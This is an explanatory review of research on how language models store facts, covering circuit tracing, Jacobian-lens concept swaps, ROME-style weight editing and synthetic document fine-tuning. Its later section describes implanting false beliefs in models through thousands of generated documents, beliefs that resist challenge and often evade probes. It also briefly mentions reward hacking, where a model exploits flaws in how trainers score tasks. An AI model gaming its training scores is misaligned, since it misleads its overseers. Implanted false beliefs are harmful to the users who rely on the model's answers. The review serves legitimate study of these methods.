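To check that their test did not always find transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised pair, with the prompt's first token determining which rule applied. They disabled parts of the models and confirmed that six of them used mainly attention heads for copying and mainly MLP layers for recall. In these six models, the average transfer efficiency between the rules was −5.6 per cent, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

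The study tests copying and, in a shorter replication, subject-verb agreement, but not factual recall. Its circuits consist of connections between whole components, whereas Kamath and colleagues used features. It is unknown whether circuits made of features vary in the same misleading way.

Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that one attention head can keep the same general role while carrying different signals for different prompts. So although the same heads in Haiku helped to judge both bananas and sums, they did not necessarily perform the same computation in each case.

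### A transfer test for the banana

To apply the test to bananas, researchers would first need circuits for both tasks. They could choose fruits whose colours Haiku can both state and judge, then trace "The color of a banana is" and the true and false statements. They would have to repeat this with different wordings and fruits, keeping the connections that recur. They would then add the connections specific to completion to the shared core and see whether judgement improved. Separately, they would add the connections specific to judgement to the core and see whether completion improved.

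A low score would be hard to interpret, however. The copying experiment changed only the tokens, not the task. Here one task ends in a colour and the other in "Yes" or "No", so the last part of the two circuits would differ even if both used a single record. The researchers would need to keep both tasks' output stages intact and test only the connections that supply the banana's colour. They would also have to preserve only those connections, not everything else the same components send. In the copying experiment, keeping the extra connections raised the core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

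A more direct test would be to swap part of the pattern for "banana" so that Haiku completes the sentence with "red" but still describes the banana's shape and taste correctly. Replacing the whole pattern with the one for "strawberry" would probably change the answers on both tasks, but this would only show that both depend on which fruit the model has read about. Anthropic's J-lens, which finds activity patterns that make Claude more likely to say a given word later, might help the researchers find the narrower pattern to change.

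They could then make the same change while Haiku judges the two statements. If both tasks use one record of the colour, the model should now reject "yellow" and accept "red". If it still accepts "yellow", it probably judges from a separate record, provided that the change was made before the concordance heads read from "banana". To check that the result holds in both directions, they could also find a change to the banana's colour that alters the verdict and apply it during completion. Changing the stated colour would not be enough, because the completion prompt doesn't state one.

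## Shared representations that many computations use

Researchers at Anthropic have run experiments like the proposed banana swap, using US states, countries and animals. They replaced a model's internal pattern for one entity with its pattern for another and checked whether the model's answers changed to match.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer is Austin, and the prompt does not mention Texas, the bridge entity that links the two cities. The researchers used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, replacing the MLP layers with 30 million features, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

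In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that lead the model to name a capital. These last features and the Texas features together led to "Austin". The graph also contained a path from Dallas to "Austin" that skipped Texas, so the model used both routes at once.

Because the graph describes the replacement features, the researchers tested it in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. Activating those features in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features changed the answer to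 Sacramento. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the later steps must have used the features for the state.

So the strict form of the joining claim is false for this prompt. How often models work this way is less clear, because Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where the method worked and estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Some swaps also needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new entity was not a US state.

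### Features shared across languages and sums

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

Swapping features between prompts confirmed that the languages shared part of the computation. The researchers replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for size with features for temperature, again from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language. The synonym swap required six times the features' normal activation, so it shows that later steps can use these features in each language,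 but not that they do so at normal activation.

To look beyond single prompts, the researchers compared paragraphs with their translations, using the measure

overlap = features active in both texts / features active in either text

Overlap was highest in the middle layers, and the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets. English still had an advantage, because the multilingual features connected more strongly to English output words. This arrangement fits the studies summarised in *PolyFact*, which found that some failures to transfer facts between languages arise in the steps that convert text into and out of a shared representation.

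The antonym features represent concepts and operations. Another feature is closer to a stored fact: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Haiku used this feature to calculate 36 + 59. The feature was also active when Haiku predicted the end of a time interval in a table of astronomical measurements, and when it predicted the year of publication from a journal's volume number in an academic citation. In the citation, replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

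Haiku's arithmetic therefore works somewhat like a database with a single source of truth, where quite different tasks use the same record. However, all of these tasks go from the two numbers to their sum. None requires finding the number that, added to 36, makes 95, so the example isn't evidence for or against the direction claim.

### The Jacobian lens

Tracing features in this way requires a large set of trained replacements for each model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, and used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later in the text. (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of tokens, so a long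 word may have no direction of its own.)

The method starts from a small change to the vector at one layer and asks how the last layer's vectors change as a result. It averages the answer over many texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The derivative, called a Jacobian, is a table of how much a slight change in each number in the first vector changes each number in the second. E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Averaging keeps mainly the general effect of a pattern, which a single prompt would mix with the pattern's use in that particular text.

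To read a vector h, the researchers apply

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and W_U is the unembedding. The result is a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026), an independent commentary, describes a similar result with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, in which "spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34.

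The J-space is the set of vectors that can be built by adding together positive amounts of a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and its contents are readable only after roughly the first third of the layers. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the same units also carry the rest of the model's activity, so the J-space isn't a separate part of the network. They add that 25 probably overstates how much it can hold, because several words often describe one idea. With lists of unrelated words, only one or two were present in any single layer, and about six across all the layers.

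### From France to China

The lens can also replace one concept with another. Suppose a vector contains 4 units of the "France" direction, 1 unit of the "China" direction and a remainder r. A swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves r unchanged:

4 · France + 1 · China + r → 1 · France + 4 · China + r

Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, France for China, in several prompts about France. The model's answers changed from Paris to Beijing for the capital, from French to Chinese for the language, and from Europe to Asia for the continent. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds that the currency changed to the yuan. It argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

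The argument is convincing for countries but less so for other kinds of concept. The full test covered 16 kinds of question, with 12 swaps for each:

| Concepts | Swaps that gave the matching answer |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total to 101. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. For numbers, the model may calculate outside the J-space, or its pattern for a number may differ from the direction for the number word. *J-Space* treats the overall result as good evidence that different computations reuse a concept, but not that the concept fully controls the answer.

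Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, explains why a model might develop shared patterns. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", the next sentences could be about his sport or his city, so it retrieves many facts about him at once. If "basketball" has the same pattern for every player, any later computation can use it without a special connection to Jordan. But if only one component supplies a piece of information and only one uses it, they don't need a common format. Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, therefore expects some concepts to bypass the shared patterns.

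### From spider to ant

The same kind of swap works on a bridge entity. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" in the question about the animal that spins webs changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, the answer changed to match the new bridge entity 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A changed answer does not prove that the model looked up a second fact, because the pattern for the bridge entity might already contain part of the answer. Nanda considers the possibility that a model represents both France and Paris through a general idea of Frenchness:

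France ≈ French + country

Paris ≈ French + capital city

If China and Beijing have the same structure, then

China − France ≈ Beijing − Paris

On the Frenchness explanation, replacing France with China would turn Paris into Beijing without any lookup of China's capital, so swapping the bridge entity and swapping the answer should work at about the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. Nanda therefore thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude. But the comparison used two-hop questions, so it doesn't directly rule out the explanation for the France-to-China swaps in the single-fact prompts.

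Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also tried to replicate the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They confirmed the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words. For two-hop questions, swapping the bridge entity had some effect, but swapping the answer always had a larger one. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs like France and Paris, whose patterns are closely related. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. The replication supports using the lens to read concepts, but the best evidence that the second lookup uses the bridge entity still comes from Claude.

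Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the model's activity. For each bridge entity in 90 two-hop questions, they averaged the model's activity over other prompts that implied the same entity. This gave them a pattern for the entity that didn't depend on the lens, which they then split into its J-space part and the remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
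|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged pattern | 61% |
| Remainder of the averaged pattern | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The J-space part typically made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the averaged pattern, but it had most of the effect.

### Answering without the J-space

If answering two-hop questions depends on the J-space, removing it should hurt performance on them more than on tasks that need no intermediate result. To test this, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers. They left in the directions for words the model was about to output, so that they wouldn't just be deleting its answers.

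With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, copy answers from a passage and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, about as well as before. Anthropic therefore lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space.

However, scores also fell sharply on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, to well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. The model's simple recall held up only when the question supplied the options. This resembles the models that could recognise a name but not produce it. But many trivia questions describe something indirectly, so the model may need a hidden intermediate step to answer them. Either way, this experiment doesn't show that a model can produce simple facts without the J-space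 when it isn't given options.

The model's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately.

### Two routes to the same information

For some tasks, a model uses a piece of information without using its pattern in the J-space. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the positions of the question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

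The pattern was similar across eight passages. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often for all the tasks, but only naming the language and answering questions about it depended on that pattern. *J-Space* interprets this as evidence that there are at least two routes to the same fact and that the swap disrupts one of them.

The information here comes from the prompt, so the experiment does not show that the weights hold two records. The swap also left the passage's Spanish words in place, and the model may have continued the text by following them directly. Still, the model's answer and its continuation can conflict over something it has correctly identified. Producing a fact and judging it could therefore be separate in a similar way, although this experiment did not test that.

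A second experiment shows that a model can bring information into the J-space when a question requires it. Language models track the number of characters in a line of text, which helps them predict where the line will break. While Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a passage, no character count appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

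The researchers have not identified what brings a representation into the J-space. If this step can fail for facts stored in the weights, a model could use a fact in one task but be unable to state it in another, even though it stores the fact only once.

Even within the J-space, different tasks use a concept in different ways. One test used 63 short texts, including one that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers asked the model to name the country in some trials and any other country in others. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when it was supposed to avoid France, it failed about five times as often. So if one task doesn't need a pattern at a particular layer, other tasks may still need it there.

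### Shared concepts and shared facts

The France-to-China swap shows that lookups of a capital, a language and a currency can all start from one pattern for the country. This is strong evidence for a shared concept but not for a shared fact, because a model can use the same patterns for France and Paris in both directions and still have two one-way links. The swap changed only the country from which the lookup started, not the lookup itself. Swapping Paris for Beijing in "Paris is the capital of" would not settle the matter either, because the answer should become China whether the model has one two-way link or two one-way links. The small transformers of Zhang and colleagues likewise combined shared patterns for entities with separately stored facts.

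Gurnee and colleagues found one-way links of this kind in Claude's handling of languages. One feature responds to the concept of water in a French context and promotes the start of the French word "eau". The concept is common to many languages, but this feature leads only from the concept to the word. The model needs some other component to get from "eau" to the concept when it reads the word in a sentence.

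The swaps weaken one explanation of the reversal curse, at least for well-known countries. Wang and Sun suggested that a model represents an entity differently when its name is in the input and when the model is about to output it. The J-lens finds the direction that leads a model to output "France", yet changing that direction also changed what the model retrieved when "France" was in its input. The two roles therefore seem to share a pattern in Claude's middle layers. Invented people may be different, because their names appear in far fewer training contexts and often in only one role.

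The original lens can't easily test this, because it has directions only for single tokens and most full names contain several. The researchers tried to get around this by averaging the model's activity just before a longer name was due to appear. They used the resulting patterns to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's activity during a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from Russian to German. They describe this extension as a proof of concept with several known faults.

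The lens also shows which concepts are present but not how they are connected. A list containing "France", "Paris" and "capital" would look the same whether the model was going from the country to its capital or from the capital to the country. In an arithmetic example, Sonnet 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by first reaching 21 and then 42. Replacing 21 with 63 changed the answer to 133 (63 × 2 + 7), while replacing 42 with 63 changed it to 70 (63 + 7). The model evidently kept track of which step each number belonged to, but the lens would list "63" in both cases.

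To find out whether a model has one link between France and Paris or two, researchers would have to change the link while leaving both concepts intact.

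## Editing, implanting and removing facts

Editing changes the model's weights, whereas swapping patterns during a run does not. A researcher can therefore try to edit the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris while leaving the model's patterns for both intact. If the model uses one record of the tower's location for every purpose, the edit should change every answer that depends on that location.

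The best-known experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are small by today's standards. Later researchers have kept many of the original tests but changed the methods and some of the conclusions.

### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls a fact.

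Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save its internal activity. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes the right answer, Seattle, less likely. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore the saved activity at one layer and one position. The effect of that piece of activity is

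effect = P(Seattle, with noise and the activity restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the contributions of MLP layers at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject at the end of its name and that attention later copies the answer to the last position, which is close to the lookup account.

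### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

ROME treats one matrix in an MLP layer, W, as a memory that returns a value v for each key k, so that Wk ≈ v. A key in ROME is a whole pattern of activity, whereas in the key-value account of Geva and colleagues each key belongs to one neuron. Using ROME to change the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Rome would take three steps.

The researcher first finds the key, k\*, by placing "Eiffel Tower" after 50 short random texts and averaging the activity that enters W at the end of the name. The next step is to search for a value, v\*, that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome" when the layer outputs it at that position. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, the researcher replaces W with

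Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C describes how keys typically vary, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. The numerator of Λ is the difference between the output the researcher wants and the present one. When the input is k\*, the added term supplies exactly this difference, and the output becomes v\*. When the input is some other key, k, the term supplies only a share of it:

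share = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The factor C⁻¹ keeps this share small for most keys. If the share for the Louvre is 0.05, the layer's output for the Louvre moves towards Rome by 5 per cent of the difference.

The formula also shows why the edit works in only one direction. A question that names only Rome produces a key for Rome. Even if that key had a large share, the edit would add more of the pattern that leads to the answer "Rome", not one that leads to "Eiffel Tower". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing a fact in both directions takes two ROME edits.

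ROME worked very well by the usual checks. The researchers tested it on false statements to which GPT-2 XL had assigned low probability. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100.0 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when they paraphrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, it remained more probable than the new one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. Some edits had effects well beyond the edited sentence. For example, after an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

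A complete edit of the tower's location should change the answers to some other questions and leave others as they were.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer after a complete edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Where would you go to see the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Another name | La Tour Eiffel is in the city of | Rome |
| Edited fact, then a known one | The Eiffel Tower is in a city in the country of | Italy |
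| Known fact, then the edited one | The tower named after Gustave Eiffel is in the city of | Rome |
| Reverse | Is the Eiffel Tower one of the sights of Rome? | Yes |
| Same subject, unrelated fact | The Eiffel Tower opened in the year | 1889 |
| Similar subject | The Louvre is in the city of | Paris |

### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested consequences of this kind for thousands of edits. They counted only edits that changed the fact itself, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. Average accuracy for three editing methods ranged from 38 to 66 per cent, depending on the model and the set of facts.

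Edits carried over to other names for the same subject at least 86.8 per cent of the time, but other consequences followed much less often. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.9 per cent on questions that combined the edited fact with a known fact about the new answer, as in the Italy example. It scored 26.5 per cent on facts that followed logically from the edit, such as who a person's siblings are after an edit to who their mother is.

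Other results from the same experiments suggest that the edits damaged the model, although these failures look like evidence of separate entries. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 37.6 per cent of questions about other facts on the same subject, which the edit should have left unchanged. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures for each of several models. If an untouched second record had caused these failures, the model should have given the old answer. After ROME edits, a LLaMA model gave the old answer in 20.5 per cent of its failures. In 45 per cent it gave no answer, writing something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text.

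Well-known subjects were harder to edit consistently. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on the logical consequences of an edit was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. A popular subject has more related facts, and many of them probably appear explicitly in the training text. A model trained on many sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in France may have a direct link from the tower to the country, which remains after an edit changes the tower's city.

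Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, focused on questions that join two to four facts, and edited up to four of those facts. In one example, they changed the creator of the film *WALL-E* to James Watt and moved the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model then had to name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in per cent.

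| | Every fact in the chain recalled separately | Multi-hop question | Multi-hop question with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

MEND uses a second network to turn a training step into a local edit, and MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts at once. With all three methods, the model could usually state the new facts but rarely combine them.

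The joining claim explains only part of this. With ROME, writing out the steps brought accuracy up to only half of the nearly 40 per cent that it should have returned to if the model only had trouble combining facts inside one run. This may be because the model didn't always recall the edited facts while writing out its steps, even though it could give them when asked directly. When Zhong and colleagues left the weights alone and supplied the edits as text that the model could look up at each step, GPT-J scored 38.9 per cent.

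### Edits in the reverse direction

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested edited models on reverse questions. After changing "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England", they asked the model to name the capital of England and to judge whether it was Paris. They used only cases in which the unedited model gave neither of the answers that the edit would make correct, so the reverse scores all started at zero. For relations with many correct answers, such as the sights of Rome, they used only the judgement question.

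The current version of the paper includes newer methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Edited direction | Reverse question | Reverse judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.69 | 0.24 | 34.86 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45 | 0.88 | 30.24 |
| WISE | 98.58 | 4.08 | 41.22 |
| New fact in the prompt, with examples | 97.99 | 51.78 | 76.83 |

AlphaEdit, from 2025, works much like ROME but restricts each change so as to protect other facts. WISE leaves the original weights unchanged and stores edits in additional memory.

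Part of the failure comes from a competing fact. The model has learned that London is the capital of England, and an edit to Paris doesn't remove that fact. Even with the new fact in the prompt, the model answered only about half of the reverse questions correctly, and most of its errors repeated the original answer. But competition can't explain why most methods failed to make the new answer any more probable than before. Berglund and colleagues found the same after fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented celebrities.

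For ROME and similar methods, this result is little evidence of how the model stored the original fact. The question about England's capital doesn't mention Paris, so there is no reason to expect it to activate a memory whose key is Paris. The judgement does mention Paris, yet AlphaEdit scored only 30.24 per cent. The model may judge statements from a separate record, as the judging claim holds, or it may have rejected Paris because it still linked England to London.

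### Editing a fact where it is not

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers as evidence that the model stores facts there. Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit worked in that layer.

The tracing results were almost unrelated to how well ROME's edits worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for the facts that tracing placed there. ROME achieved 99 per cent of the possible improvement at layer 6, and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last.

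A successful edit in one layer isn't evidence that the model stored the fact there. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers and that a strong contribution from one can override the rest. They still see value in causal tracing, which shows where activity carries information about a fact during a run, but not where to change the weights.

This also weakens the argument that a failed edit shows the model stored the fact in separate entries. Suppose GPT-J had a single record of the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 18, and an edit in layer 6 overrode it without erasing it. Prompts like the one used for the edit would produce "Rome", but a prompt that activated the new memory less strongly might still produce "Paris". The model would appear to have two records of the location, but the second would exist only because the researcher had added it.

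### Is the tool too crude?

More recent work also suggests that some editing methods are crude. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) introduces tests that negate a query. Edited models often gave the same answer to a statement and its negation, which they should not do, and the researchers conclude that much of the apparent success of editing comes from shortcuts. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that some components of GPT-2 Large are active when it answers multi-hop questions but not when it recalls a single fact. An edit fitted to the single fact would miss these components, and an editing method that first maps them did substantially better on multi-hop questions.

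Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, makes the most detailed case that the editing method is at fault. If fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, for example, the model can name her country but not its head of state. Shi tested 213 such questions, each combining an edited fact with one the model usually knew. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 54 per cent of the original versions before any edit and 30 per cent of the edited versions after fine-tuning.

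To find the cause, Shi looked at the vector at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of" followed by the woman's name. Fine-tuning had not moved this vector closer to the model's usual pattern for the new country. When Shi replaced the vector with that pattern in a middle layer, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from between 21 and 28 per cent to about 55 per cent for all the ordinary editing methods tested. Inserting the pattern for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. The model could therefore use the second fact, but fine-tuning had trained it to output "Japan" without making it represent the woman's country as Japan.

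Shi then added a term to the training loss:

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the vector at the end of the phrase and e is the unedited model's vector when it reads "This is about Japan". Another term keeps the countries of a few other people unchanged. With these additions and no multi-hop examples, accuracy on the 213 questions rose to 71 per cent, higher than the model's score with its own knowledge. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. The added training uses phrases much like those in the test questions, which may make the comparison with the model's own knowledge too favourable. The insertion experiment doesn't have this problem.

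This is strong evidence that failures on two-hop questions after an edit need not come from an inability to combine facts. It also supports Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that a model learns the bridge entity as an answer but can't use it as a starting point. But fine-tuning is ordinary next-token training on a small set of texts. If it produces a fact that a model can state but not use, the model has stored that fact separately for one task, at least until it sees the fact in more contexts. This is true even if the separation occurs because fine-tuning is a crude tool.

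Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, addressed the objection by applying the same edits to models that had learned the same facts in different ways. They trained transformers with 206 million parameters on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the text left out who was whose mother or father, although the model could infer this from statements about sons, daughters, husbands and wives. Every model learned the training text perfectly. With strong weight decay, some models also inferred nearly all the missing facts, while others still failed.

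The researchers looked for a relation in the models' activity with the formula

score = sᵀMo

where s and o are the vectors for two people and M is a matrix for a relation such as "husband". The score can serve both directions, because sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs. Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" should therefore give one for "wife". Multiplying two matrices should combine their relations, so that "husband" and "mother" give "father". In a model that could reverse facts, this formula identified the right person more than 95 per cent of the time in the middle layers, and the swapped and multiplied matrices worked well too. In a model that couldn't, accuracy was low and often near the one third expected by chance.

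Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned part of one MLP layer to replace a woman's husband with a different man, and repeated this for 50 couples. Both kinds of model almost always named the new husband. The model that could reverse facts also tended to name the woman as his wife and him as the father of her children, while the other model failed almost entirely on these questions. Across models, the accuracy of the formula accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in how well edits spread to related facts.

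The tool was the same, so its crudeness can't explain the difference. The result is also the best evidence so far that a transformer can store a fact so that a change in one direction carries over to the other. But the models were small and the text was artificial. Members of a family also shared two of their three names, so an edit fitted to the wife's name could have affected how the model processed her new husband's. The model that could reverse facts also kept unrelated facts intact more reliably than the other did, however, so the edit didn't simply affect the whole family. Kim and colleagues don't know whether large models trained on ordinary text have the same structure.

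An editor could also write each direction of a fact separately. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes this for diffusion models, in which an edit fitted to one key can still fail to change the answer to the reverse question. A model edited this way might pass every reverse test and still have two entries per fact, like the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained to fill in blanks.

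### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

Another way to change what a model says is to train it on many documents written as if a false claim were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, another model wrote news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other texts that supported it. The researchers fine-tuned the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with a persuasive prompt.

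The 24 false claims ranged from plausible to absurd. One was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers' main example was that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F, when it is 350°F.

The generality tests were tasks in which the claim mattered but didn't come up directly, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Models trained on the documents generally used the false claim in these tasks, except for the most absurd claims, and so did models with the persuasive prompt. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest.

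The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the claim. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that agreed with the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it. Longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, made little difference in tests with Qwen3-32B.

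In a third kind of test, which looked inside the model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then applied them to the implanted claims. For most claims, the probes classified the implanted version as true and the real fact as false. They did the same when the claim was only in the prompt, so this result doesn't show that the weights held a new record. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods. These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even the successful detections may reflect, for example, the unusual style of the synthetic documents rather than a different kind of storage.

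These results show that a new fact can affect many different tasks, which AlphaEdit's edits rarely did. They are weaker evidence that the model stores the fact in a single shared record, because the documents described the false claim along with its background and consequences, so the model may have learned many separate but consistent associations. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were a key reason the method worked, much as varied biographies helped models use facts to answer new questions in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The generality tests also started from cakes or bakeries, and none required the model to recall cakes when given 450°F.

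One case fits the judging claim. The model trained on the false law of gravity used an inverse cube law when it solved physics problems, but it could identify that law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had presumably already read the true law many times, and the new documents seem to have added a second record without removing the first.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that in early experiments with this method, models stated the implanted claim when asked directly but often didn't use it in other tasks. That work used about 4,600 documents per claim, far fewer than Slocum and colleagues. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that implanting beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score a task, didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour that can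 develop when a model learns to do this. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model once on many claims, so that it would accept any claim in its prompt without separate training for each. This worked nearly as well as the original method on some tests but fell short on others, and it worked better when the training included more claims.

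### Removing a fact

Developers may also want to remove a fact from a model, such as someone's private details or dangerous technical information. Training for this purpose is called unlearning. If a model stores a fact separately for each direction or task, removing one copy would leave the others in place, and a test that asked for the fact only in the form the training targeted would miss them.

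Hase and colleagues tested a simple kind of removal. GPT-J completes "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Spain", and they changed the weights to make that answer as improbable as possible. Knowing where causal tracing located the fact barely helped them choose which layer to change. Their scores covered the original prompt, paraphrases and similar subjects, but not the reverse direction or questions that use the location as an intermediate step, so a good score wouldn't show that the fact was gone.

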